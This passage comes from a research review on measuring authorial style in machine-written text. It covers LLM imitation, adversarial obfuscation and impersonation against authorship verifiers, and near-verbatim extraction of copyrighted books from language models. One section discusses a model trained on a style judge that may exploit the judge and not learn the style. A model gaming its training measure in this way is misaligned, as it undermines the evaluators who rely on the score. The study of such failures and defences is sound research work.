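Imitations were 0.167 less similar to the wrong bloggers than real posts were. Failure to capture the target's style cannot explain that difference, because the imitations were not meant to match those bloggers. The remaining 0.092 of the shortfall (0.130 minus 0.038) is the individual resemblance that the imitations lacked. If the two effects add up, about two-thirds of the gap between the imitations and the bloggers' own posts is common to all the generated text.

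Even the 0.038 probably overstates how closely the imitations resemble the bloggers' writing. The average of 0.497 includes the control posts, which were written without any sample to copy and still scored 0.484, so some of the resemblance must have come from the blogger's subject matter. Subject matter may also have helped LUAR tell the imitations apart, since the five posts written for each blogger drew on that blogger's topics.

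The general offset is large. Qwen's posts for two different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, higher than the 0.756 for two sets of posts by the same person. Machine style may not explain all of the offset, however. The prompts asked for two or three paragraphs, while real blog posts take many forms. One blogger had written a list of links to entries from a year earlier, and the model turned a summary of it into a reflection on personal growth. *PersonalBench* acknowledges that this difference in format may inflate the gap.

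Newer models show a similar separation. Gupta and Ishihara plotted the LUAR embeddings of their Amazon reviews in two dimensions, using a technique that keeps similar texts close together. The reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro were largely separate from the human ones, while the reviews from the simple and complex prompts were mixed together. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, general-purpose embeddings still captured some features of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar in the imitations, but more weakly and in different proportions than in the novels.

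An analyst can cancel most of the offset by testing whether an imitation is closer to its target than to other writers. On that test, Sawant's imitations had an AUC of 0.632, compared with 0.96 for real posts in groups of five. This comparison is a better measure of how well the model captured individual bloggers than the finding that every method scored below 0.626. The comparison also matters in authorship disputes, because a genuine letter polished by a chatbot may get a low similarity score for the same reason that a forgery does.

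### Which metric to trust, and whether to combine them

The better metric can depend on the genre. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, took 600 passages of 500 words and paired the human author's next 500 words with a continuation by GPT-4o. Style-Embedding and a GPT-4o judge were each used to pick the human continuation, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Style-Embedding chose the one closer to the opening passage, and the judge chose after reading all three texts.

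| Genre | Style-Embedding | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% |
| All six genres | 82% | 68% |

On podcasts the judge did worse than guessing, so it usually mistook its own model's prose for the human speaker's. Abbas attributes its success with fiction to sensitivity to meaning and narrative. A simpler possibility is that the judge had memorized the novels and could recognize the real next page without assessing style. The fiction came from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

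*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison and recommends combining metrics. Its 636 cases cover eight kinds of writing, including emails, song lyrics and scientific abstracts. Each case tests whether a metric scores the correct one of two texts as closer in style to a short sample. In one test, the correct text is by the sample's author and the other is of a different genre. In another, the other text is of the same genre but by someone else. In the hardest test, a language model wrote both texts from the same request, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without, and the text written with the sample counted as correct.

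| Metric | Different genre | Same genre, different author | Generated with or without a sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared short word sequences) | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% | 73.3% |
| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Best combination | 96.7% | 80.2% | 69.3% | 82.1% |

The best combination was a vote among BLEU, ROUGE-1 (another word-overlap measure), StyleDistance and GPT-4.1 that gave more accurate metrics more weight. It beat GPT-4.1 alone by 0.6 percentage points, about a dozen of 1,908 decisions, and was slightly worse at telling authors apart. The advantage may be luck, because it is small and this was the best of the combinations the researchers tried. Combining metrics helped more when no strong judge was available. A vote among word-overlap measures and style embeddings averaged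 78.0 per cent, against 73.3 per cent for BLEU, the best single metric in that vote.

Voting works when metrics make different mistakes, as these do. On the authorship test, ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance had similar accuracy but disagreed in 35 per cent of cases. Two metrics with that accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree in about 44 per cent. ROUGE-1 and BLEU, which both count shared words, disagreed in only 22 per cent.

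The low scores in the last test are hard to interpret because the test assumes that a sample always brings the generated text closer to the author. Sawant's samples raised LUAR similarity by only 0.024. If a sample made no difference or made the imitation worse, the test would mark an accurate metric wrong.

The wording of the prompt also affects model judges. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38 per cent, below chance, with a prompt that allowed answers such as "both" or "none". Requiring it to choose one text removed these unusable answers, but its average rose only to 51 per cent, close to chance. In a small side study by Jangra and colleagues, human judges agreed with one another less often about style (an agreement ratio of 0.64) than about content (0.78).

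### Writers judging their own style

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people judge whether a text sounds like them. Maier and colleagues took the letters and vows for their test of GPT-5.5 from this experiment. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each of the 81 participants wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts by o4-mini, and rated how well each of the six texts captured their style.

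Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own writing on LUAR, but the edited texts were still much closer to other machine drafts than to the participants' unaided work, by 1.43 standard deviations. The participants, however, rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as almost equally true to their style, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. The correlation between ratings and LUAR scores was positive but weak (0.244), so one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

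Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may overlook traces of machine style because they watch for a few famous signs, such as dashes or the word "delve", or that LUAR may respond to features that writers do not regard as part of their style. The edits suggest that the final drafts contained both the writer's style and the machine's. Participants' edits moved each draft more towards their own style than towards other participants' styles. Some edits were very personal, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable", and even apparent typing errors raised the similarity. Yet the edited drafts resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the participant's own unaided writing, so the parts that people left alone were much the same for everyone.

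LUAR may have understated the match because the comparison texts were written for different tasks, and a person's apology will not sound much like their wedding vows. The study also did not ask the friends and relatives who normally receive such letters, even though they would be the best judges.

### Expert and general readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues had 28 expert readers and 516 college-educated general readers choose between the machine and human imitations. Their published odds ratios make the readers' preferences look stronger than they were, because each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. The table converts the ratios into approximate shares of choices.

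| Machine's passage chosen as | Experts, prompted model | General readers, prompted model | Experts, fine-tuned model | General readers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truer to the author's style | 29% | 51% | 74% | 80% |
| Better written | 27% | 57% | 58% | 70% |

With prompted models, general readers and experts gave different answers to the same question. The general readers' 51 per cent for style does not establish that machine and human imitations were equally good, because readers who cannot judge closeness to an author's style would also split about evenly. The general readers' agreement with one another was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the experts. In the companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, general readers explained their choices mostly in terms of flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice,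 imagery and syntax. A style metric validated against one group could therefore fail against the other.

The experts disliked prompted text partly because it showed signs of machine writing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the higher the detector's score, the less often experts chose the passage as truer to the author. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. The question about LUAR therefore applies to human readers too, since a reader who rejects an imitation as unlike the author may be objecting to signs of machine writing.

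Fine-tuning seems to have removed those habits and added some of the author's. The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors, excluding the passages used for comparison. For 29 of the 30, readers preferred the machine's passage on style more than half the time, and the amount of training text made no clear difference. The generated passages overlapped little with the originals (ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23), so copying is unlikely to explain the preference.

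These readers saw a genuine passage by the author and chose which of two imitations was closer to it. Talented students wrote the human imitations from a detailed outline, for $75 a passage. An AI imitation can beat theirs three times in four and still be easy to tell from the author's own work. Testing for that would require mixing a genuine passage in with the imitations.

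## Deliberate attempts to fool style measures

Jamie Starbuck's emails in the name of his dead wife, Debbie, show how hard it is to copy another person's habits on purpose. He copied her semicolons but used them with his own grammar. Roemling and Grieve (2024) report in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* that Jamie normally used few semicolons, and that the disputed emails had even more than Debbie's own writing.

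Measures would treat this mistake differently. A version of Cosine Delta that included punctuation would count the extra semicolons as evidence that Debbie was the author, because it ignores exaggeration, while ordinary Delta would penalise the excess. LambdaG, which uses the order of words and punctuation marks, might also detect where the semicolons were placed. The linguists, Grant and Grieve (2022), explain in *The Starbuck Case* that they kept their roles in the analysis separate to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already expects.

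Starbuck's emails were an impersonation, which is harder than obfuscation, where writers only hide their own style. Almost any change makes a text less like its author's usual writing, but an impersonator has to match the habits of one particular person.

### Untrained writers

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested both hiding one's own style and imitating another writer's, using 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of formal writing, such as essays and reports, and then wrote two passages of about 500 words. In one they described their neighbourhood while hiding their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of his novel *The Road*. The whole task took about an hour.

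The researchers then ran three attribution methods on the passages. Two did no better than guessing on the disguised passages. The third, which used 557 features of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, did a little better. Several participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and the passages do have shorter sentences and simpler words.

When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the methods attributed up to 67 per cent of the imitations to him. The method with 557 features was about half as likely as the others to make that mistake. But McCarthy was the only novelist on the list. A third-person account of someone getting out of bed, told in short sentences, looks more like *The Road* than like a college essay, so the methods might have attributed some of these passages to McCarthy even if they imitated him badly.

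The original experiment had no control group of people who wrote on the same topics without disguise. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) describes a new version that added one. Every participant wrote about their neighbourhood, and the researchers randomly assigned them to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy. With ten candidates, attribution found the right writer for 40 per cent of the normal passages and 20 per cent of the passages with either kind of disguise, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

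Disguise therefore halved accuracy but left it above chance. Part of the collapse in the 2012 results came from the change of topic, because the high accuracy before disguise was measured on essays in which each person tended to write about the same subjects. The groups in the new experiment had only 17 to 27 people, so its figures are rough.

The two experiments also found different effects from machine translation. In 2012, translating a passage into German or Japanese and back cut accuracy from about 65 to 50 per cent for two methods and from 85 to 75 per cent for the third, and it often garbled the meaning. Translation software had improved by the time of the replication, whose participants wrote in 2019, and translating a passage into Japanese and back reduced accuracy about as much as imitating McCarthy did. However, some misspellings remained after translation, and a habitual misspelling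 can identify a writer.

### Small open models against one verifier

Language models make both kinds of attack quicker. Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, used models that anyone can download, most of them with 11 billion parameters or fewer, against a single verifier called BigBird. This is the long-input model that did well on PAN's 2021 fan fiction. The researchers set its threshold at the equal-error point, a score of 0.29, and attacked only pairs of texts that it had judged correctly:

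attack success rate = pairs whose correct verdict the attack reversed ÷ pairs attacked

In tests of obfuscation, a model paraphrased one of two texts by the same person. On fan fiction, the success rate ranged from 6 per cent with PEGASUS, a model built for summarizing, to 83 per cent with Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, reached 80 per cent. On celebrities' tweets, Mistral reached 92 per cent and DIPPER 54. The verifier's accuracy began to fall only when the models had rewritten about 50 to 60 per cent of a story.

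The researchers tested impersonation by rewriting other people's stories in the style of each of the five most prolific fan fiction writers in their collection. In one method, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the target writer's stories. In the other, they gave Mistral 7B examples of the target's writing and had it analyse the style before rewriting.

| Writer imitated | Success, fine-tuned GPT-2 | Success, Mistral 7B with examples |
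|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 54% |
| B | 30% | 35% |
| C | 52% | 75% |
| D | 11% | 48% |
| E | 77% | 42% |

Alperin and colleagues report a maximum success rate of 78 per cent, which is the result for one writer, E, in a further test with a single story as the example. Success against writer D in that test was 11 per cent. Averaged over the five writers, Mistral succeeded about half the time and the larger Mixtral 8x7B 55 per cent of the time.

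A reader may still reject a forgery that reverses a style measure's verdict. In one published example, a character sighs with relief because some papers were not important. The fine-tuned GPT-2 replaced the sigh with a sentence about a woman who had "been expecting a little more", and then repeated the phrase. Anyone who knew the supposed author might well notice something wrong.

The experiment has two larger limits. It attacked only one verifier, BigBird, so it cannot show whether the same forgeries would pass a method based on function words or grammar. BigBird's training data also included other writing by the people in the test. Forensic cases usually involve people whose writing was not in the training data, and the experiment cannot show how well BigBird would resist attacks in those cases.

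### Why these results fit with the failure of prompted imitation

Zeng and Nini found that prompted imitations by GPT-4o, a much larger model, failed to fool six verifiers. Gupta and Ishihara compare that result with the one by Alperin and colleagues and call the question contested. They suggest that the attacks by Alperin and colleagues succeeded more often because they were more strategic.

Separating obfuscation from impersonation resolves most of the apparent conflict. A model that rewrites a text tends to add its own stylistic patterns, which move the text away from every human writer's style. A verifier then classifies it as "different author", which is a success if the writer wanted to hide and a failure if the writer wanted to pass as somebody else. This could explain both the 92 per cent for obfuscation and the failure of prompted imitation.

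The remaining difference is that impersonation of the fan fiction writers succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on average, while impersonation almost never succeeded in the study of emails, messages and tweets. The two studies differed in several ways. The fan fiction texts were about 250 tokens long, while the verifiers in the other study had several times as much text. Fine-tuning and a separate analysis of style are also stronger attacks than a single request to rewrite something, although the most elaborate prompt in the other study did no better than its simplest one.

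The threshold also affects the results, because a verifier set at the equal-error point accepts weaker resemblances than one set strictly to avoid false matches. Raising BigBird's threshold from 0.29 to 0.5 would have rejected some of the forgeries, but it would also have helped people trying to hide their authorship. No one has run the forgeries from one study through the other study's verifiers, so it's unknown how much each difference contributed.

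### Some authors are much easier to hide

Average success rates for author obfuscation conceal large differences between people. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, trained a separate verifier for each of 25 people who wrote film reviews, business reviews or blog posts. They then had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B paraphrase each person's texts to hide who wrote them. The best verifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after paraphrasing by GPT-4 and to 0.50 after paraphrasing by Llama. The table shows four of the ten film reviewers.

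| Film reviewer | F1, original text | F1, paraphrased by Llama 3.1 8B | F1, paraphrased by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Average of all ten | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Paraphrasing made reviewer 2 almost impossible to identify but left reviewer 4 nearly as easy to identify as before. A test of whether the results form separate groups or spread around one average gave fairly strong evidence of separate groups for Llama (p-values of 0.000 and 0.050 with two kinds of verifier) and none for GPT-4 (0.270 and 0.572).

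Llama disguised authors better than the much larger GPT-4 did, but Shokri and colleagues did not measure how well either model kept the meaning, and a model can disguise a text by changing what it says. The results also depended on the verifier. Two verifiers both scored above 0.9 on one business reviewer's original texts. After GPT-4 paraphrased those texts, the verifier that used counts of words, punctuation and similar features scored 0.28, while the neural verifier scored 0.84.

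One possible reason paraphrasing hides some authors better than others is subject matter. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve the subject, so a person who always reviews the same kind of film may stay recognizable however much the sentences change. Another possible reason is that people have different identifying habits, and a general request to paraphrase removes only some of them. Shokri and colleagues tried a version that first identified the feature that gave each author away and then had the model change it. This worked better than the general request and reduced the unevenness, but did not eliminate it.

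A whistleblower cannot tell from an average result whether paraphrasing will hide them. The same results mean that an analyst can put little trust in a "different author" verdict if a chatbot may have rewritten the text.

A disguised style can also be partly restored. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, had models hide a writer's style, imitate it and verify it in turn, using presidents' speeches, Quora posts and essays. The best verifier, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 89 per cent of the time with genuine reference samples, but only 51 to 76 per cent of the time with obfuscated ones, depending on the collection and the model that rewrote them. Hiding a style was generally more effective than imitating it, though repeated rounds of imitation gradually restored some of the original style.

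The evidence for restoration is weaker than the verification figures because it rests partly on vocabulary overlap, which barely differed between imitating an author's style and hiding it. GPT-4o mini, the best imitator, scored 0.13 for overlap with the author's writing when imitating and 0.12 when hiding the style.

### When the measure becomes the training target

A paraphrasing model does not usually receive the verifier's score, but when a model is trained directly on a style measure, every update pushes it towards whatever raises the score. Liu and colleagues openly used this kind of training to write fiction in the manner of classic novelists, not to deceive anyone. Their work still shows clearly what can go wrong with the measurement.

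They trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter story-writing model for each of four novelists, using one novel by each as the reference. Each copy wrote 16 stories per prompt. For each story, 60 per cent of the reward came from the style judge described earlier, the embedding model they had trained on partly rewritten passages. Another 30 per cent came from a second model's grade for story quality, and 10 per cent from keeping to the required length and ending. Training then made each copy more likely to write in the way that had earned higher rewards.

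| Novelist | Style score, trained 8B model | Style score, GPT-oss-120B (not trained on the judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Mark Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |
| Average | 0.893 | 0.516 |

The gap between the researchers' 8B model and the larger model, the strongest of the four they compared it with, is less impressive than it looks, because the judge that produced these scores also supplied the reward for training the 8B model. The other models had not been trained with that judge.

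The scale makes the result look stranger still. Liu and colleagues converted the judge's raw score so that 0 marks a low score for passages by different authors and 1 marks a high score for passages by the same author:

scaled score = (raw score − a) ÷ (b − a), cut off at 0 and 1

A quarter of different-author pairs score below a, and three-quarters of same-author pairs score below b. Stories that average 0.984 therefore resemble Austen, by the judge's measure, more than most pairs of passages by one novelist resemble each other. This may be partly harmless, since the model was imitating one novel while the genuine pairs came from different books. The model may also be exaggerating whatever raises the judge's score, as the blog imitations did when they showed more of the bloggers' listed traits than the bloggers' own posts did.

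If the judge had learned to associate Austen with long sentences full of semicolons, for example, every extra semicolon would raise the reward, and the model would repeat Starbuck's mistake on a larger scale. Nothing in the training distinguishes such a gain from one that comes from writing more like Austen.

Liu and colleagues kept *Pride and Prejudice* and Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the judge's training data. This guards against the judge recognizing a memorized book, but not against a writer that learns to exploit the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may still respond partly to vocabulary and meaning, and that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings, that happen to score well.

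An independent check would regrade the stories with a measure that was not used in training. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to a system that rewrites sentences in the style of authors with only 16 writing samples each. Training rewarded the system for scoring well on STAR and preserving meaning. The evaluation added a second style embedding, which the researchers had trained from scratch on Project Gutenberg books, a different measure of meaning, and ratings from human readers. The system kept its advantage under both new measures, and it was the only method that readers rated best or tied for best on every question.

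The check could have been stricter, because the replacement style measure was another embedding model and may share some of STAR's blind spots. The same paper includes an example of an automatic score for meaning going badly wrong. Another system turned a line of dialogue into "I wanted to tell you all, and tell you all", then repeated the last phrase three more times. This output scored 0.80 for preserving the meaning, while a fluent rewrite by GPT-5.1 scored 0.77.

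For the four novelists, a convincing check would use a different kind of measure, such as function-word frequencies or LambdaG. Readers would also compare, without knowing the sources, a mix of the stories, genuine passages from novels that neither the writer nor the judge had used, and passages by other writers of the same period. The check would also count wording shared with the reference novel, since copied sentences raise a style score too. The trained model would have learned something about Austen's style if it kept most of its lead, but mainly about the judge if the lead almost disappeared.

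### Defences

An analyst who cannot identify the author of a disguised text may still be able to tell that it is disguised. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a classifier on ordinary and disguised writing by 68 people, most of whom had done the same tasks as in the McCarthy experiment. It distinguished ordinary from disguised writing with an F1 score of 96.6 per cent, and obfuscation from imitation with a score of 87 per cent.

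These figures are probably too high for real cases. All the disguised passages described a neighbourhood or a day in the writer's life, while the ordinary ones were essays and reports. The classifier's features included common word sequences, so it could have succeeded partly by recognizing the assignment.

Afroz and colleagues also tested the classifier on other kinds of deception. They used winning entries from contests for imitating Hemingway and Faulkner, and "A Gay Girl in Damascus", a blog in which Thomas MacMaster, an American man, posed as a Syrian woman. Accuracy was lower on both. The blog was harder to recognize as a disguise than the short passages, but ordinary authorship methods were better at linking it to its real author. Keeping up a false style for months is difficult, and the writer's own habits have more chances to show.

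An older method, called unmasking, tries to detect that two texts share an author even when one has been disguised. It trains a program to tell the texts apart, removes the features that helped most, and repeats this several times. The program's accuracy declines slowly if different people wrote the texts, because the texts differ in many ways, but drops quickly if one person wrote both and altered a few habits in one of them. Kacmarcik and Gamon tested unmasking on the Federalist Papers, after calculating that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift a paper's attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. Unmasking detected the alteration, but they had changed only the word counts, not the text itself, and had considered only two candidate authors.

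The most promising defence against language models so far is that their writing has recognizable habits. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to identify whether a human or one of six models had written a review, and the results supported their finding that each model keeps its own preferences in vocabulary and phrasing when it imitates someone. But this defence works only if the attacker leaves those habits in place. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning on an author's works removed most of them, and a commercial detector missed nearly all the fine-tuned imitations.

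Using several different kinds of verifier should also help, because a paraphrase that stops one from recognising an author may not stop another, as the business reviewer's texts showed. An attacker who trained against all of them at once might still succeed. In the tests of these defences, the forgers finished writing before the defence was applied, so they could not revise their texts in response.

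## Experiments on word-for-word and near-verbatim copying

Most forgeries that fool a style measure consist of new sentences. Copied sentences are easier to demonstrate than imitated style, because anyone can compare the two texts side by side. Researchers who study copying disagree about how long a match must be, how many small changes it may contain, and how to combine separate matches into a share of a book. These choices can change a result by tens of percentage points.

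### Three ways to count shared words

The longest common substring is the technical name for the longest shared run of words. N-gram overlap counts how many short sequences of a fixed length, such as five words, the texts have in common. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which keeps the order of the shared words but allows gaps:

ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the longest common subsequence ÷ (words in text 1 + words in text 2)

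Some studies divide by the length of only one of the texts. The table shows all three measures for the invented passage about Marta and the late ferry, which has 27 words and so 23 five-word sequences.

| Output | Longest shared run | Five-word sequences shared | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words | 7 words | 8 of 23 | 0.91 |
| The same plot in new words | 1 word | 0 of 23 | 0.31 |
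| The same manner with new content | 3 words | 0 of 23 | 0.30 |

The near-verbatim output has 26 words and keeps 24 of the original's words in order, so its ROUGE-L is 48 ÷ 53, or 0.91.

But even uncopied text gets a moderate ROUGE-L score. The other two outputs score about 0.3, although they copy no phrase longer than "and told the", because any two English passages of this length share words like "the", "and" and "that" in roughly the same order. A ROUGE-L of 0.3 on a short text is therefore not evidence of copying.

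### Why the minimum is about 50 tokens

The usual test of memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Cooper describes 50 tokens, about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call exact matches of this length extraordinarily unlikely unless the model has memorized the text.

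Length matters because each additional word multiplies the number of ways the sentence could have gone. OLMo 2 32B's success rate of about 1.8 per cent on the next ten tokens of unseen passages gives a sense of scale. The model would do equally well if it had a probability of about 0.67 of getting each token right. At that rate, the chance of matching a longer or shorter passage would be:

5 tokens: 0.67⁵ ≈ 13 per cent

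50 tokens: 0.67⁵⁰ ≈ 2 in a billion

Real text is less uniform than this calculation assumes. Legal notices, prayers and lists can stay predictable for much longer than 50 tokens, so a long match on one of them proves little. The calculation also covers only one attempt. Chance matches become much more likely when a researcher generates thousands of outputs and looks for matches anywhere in a novel. A minimum match length of 50 tokens leaves a wide margin for this, unlike a minimum of five, which leaves none.

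This margin leads to missed matches. A copy of "The sea kept its own hours" would not count, however distinctive the phrase is, because it is only six words long.

Exact matching also fails on long texts. If a model reproduces a 5,000-word chapter but changes every thirtieth word, a test for exact matches of 37 consecutive words would find nothing. Measuring how much of a book a model can reproduce requires a method that tolerates small changes without counting scattered coincidental matches.

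### Matching long passages with small changes

Ahmed and colleagues' method compares a whole book with a long output in six steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that both texts share, then repeat the search in the text before it and the text after it until no matches remain. This gives a list of matching blocks that come in the same order in both texts.
2. Join neighbouring blocks if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word.
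3. Discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
4. Join neighbouring blocks again, this time allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by no more than three.
5. Discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words.
6. Divide the matching words that remain by the length of the book.

The result is the near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks ÷ words in the book

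Suppose that the "book" is a story of 1,000 words and that the first step finds four blocks:

| Block | Matching words | Gap before the next block, in the book | Gap before the next block, in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 word | 1 word |
| B | 12 | 8 words | 6 words |
| C | 45 | 200 words | 150 words |
| D | 18 | – | – |

The second step joins A and B into a block of 72 matching words, and the third discards D. The fourth joins the 72-word block to C, because the gaps of eight and six words are short enough and differ by only two. The resulting block has 117 matching words, not counting the unmatched words in the gaps. This passes the 100-word minimum, so the recall is 117 ÷ 1,000, or 11.7 per cent.

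If C had contained only 25 matching words, the joined block would have had 97 and been discarded in the fifth step. Recall would then have been zero, even though any reader would consider those 97 words copied. Ahmed and colleagues accept such misses to avoid false claims. Their method also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order, and it counts a passage only once however often the model repeats it.

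The filters work as intended on real outputs. In a passage of *Frankenstein* generated by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they merged six separate matches into a single block of 141 words. An output from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had several short matches with *The Da Vinci Code*, and the filters removed them all.

### Books recovered from open models

Researchers can learn most about memorization from models whose weights anyone can download, because they can see the probability of every token and control how the model chooses its words. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 50 books on 17 such models and found that some models had memorized entire books almost word for word. They supplied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with only a short piece of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and recovered nearly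 all of the book, which is more than 300 pages long. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, and got the same output every time.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports results for two versions of Meta's larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. The base version, trained only to continue text, reproduced unbroken runs of up to 2,680 words and, by the study's disputed coverage measure, up to 92 per cent of a book. The instruction-tuned version, trained further to respond to users, reproduced only 10.5 to 24.5 per cent of the same books by the same measure. A chatbot may therefore score low because of how it was trained to respond, not because it memorized little.

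For most models, outsiders do not know exactly which texts were in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training their own models. They trained some on an ordinary collection of English text and others on the same collection with planted texts, such as book passages and biographies. The models trained without the planted texts serve as a negative control, because they can continue those texts only where the wording is predictable from other text.

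The study found that the choice of metric can change whether a model is judged to have memorized a text. One reason is that memorization comes in degrees. A planted passage can become much easier for the model to predict long before the model reproduces 50 tokens of it without a mistake. A researcher who compares probabilities would then report some memorization, while one who requires exact reproduction would report none.

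### Books recovered from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues studied four commercial models, all since superseded: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. From each book, they supplied only a short piece of the opening. If the model's first response contained an unbroken run of at least 60 per cent of the words that should have come next, they had it continue, then compared everything it had written with the book.

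The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. But for most combinations of book and model, the figure was 10 per cent or less.

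A low percentage can still represent a lot of copying. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but it recovered about 3,200 words, or 4.0 per cent of the book, and its longest passage is more than twenty times the usual 37-word minimum. Grok 3 recovered only 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, but because that book is much longer, this amounts to about 3,700 words.

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the single best run. They explicitly decline to compare the models. The figures are also minimums, since the researchers recovered more from GPT-4.1 in a separate experiment that supplied more of each book's text. However, a random sample of novels would almost certainly have given lower figures than the books they chose.

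As a negative control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. As expected, no model continued its opening closely enough to pass the first test. This check is weaker than it seems, because all four models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that they may well have been trained on. That novel is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have widely used for training. The researchers also never ran the block-matching method on the new novel, so they did not measure how often that method finds copying by mistake. The case for the results rests on the length of the passages, because no one has a plausible explanation for a 6,000-word near-verbatim passage other than memorization.

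The method also ignores everything that is not near-verbatim. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* scored zero, although it kept the novel's characters and parts of its plot.

### The dispute over 85 to 90 per cent

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports similar percentages using a very different method. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a summary into a passage of prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the models had been fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 different writers, the models had been fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. None of the test books was in the fine-tuning data, so any memorized passages must come from the models' earlier training.

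The researchers divided each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the order of its sentences, and each fine-tuned model wrote 100 passages from every summary. The study's measure is book memorization coverage:

coverage = words of the book inside at least one shared run of five or more words ÷ words in the book

A run counts no matter where it occurs in the book or which of the 100 outputs it comes from. The program removes any five-word sequence that also appears in the summary, to exclude wording supplied by the prompt.

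A near-verbatim recall of 90 per cent means that one continuous output contains most of the book, in order, in passages of at least 100 words. With a coverage of 90 per cent, most of the book's words appear in fragments spread across about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Cooper, who co-wrote both book-extraction studies described above, adds that putting the fragments in order would require the book.

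#### Cooper's objections

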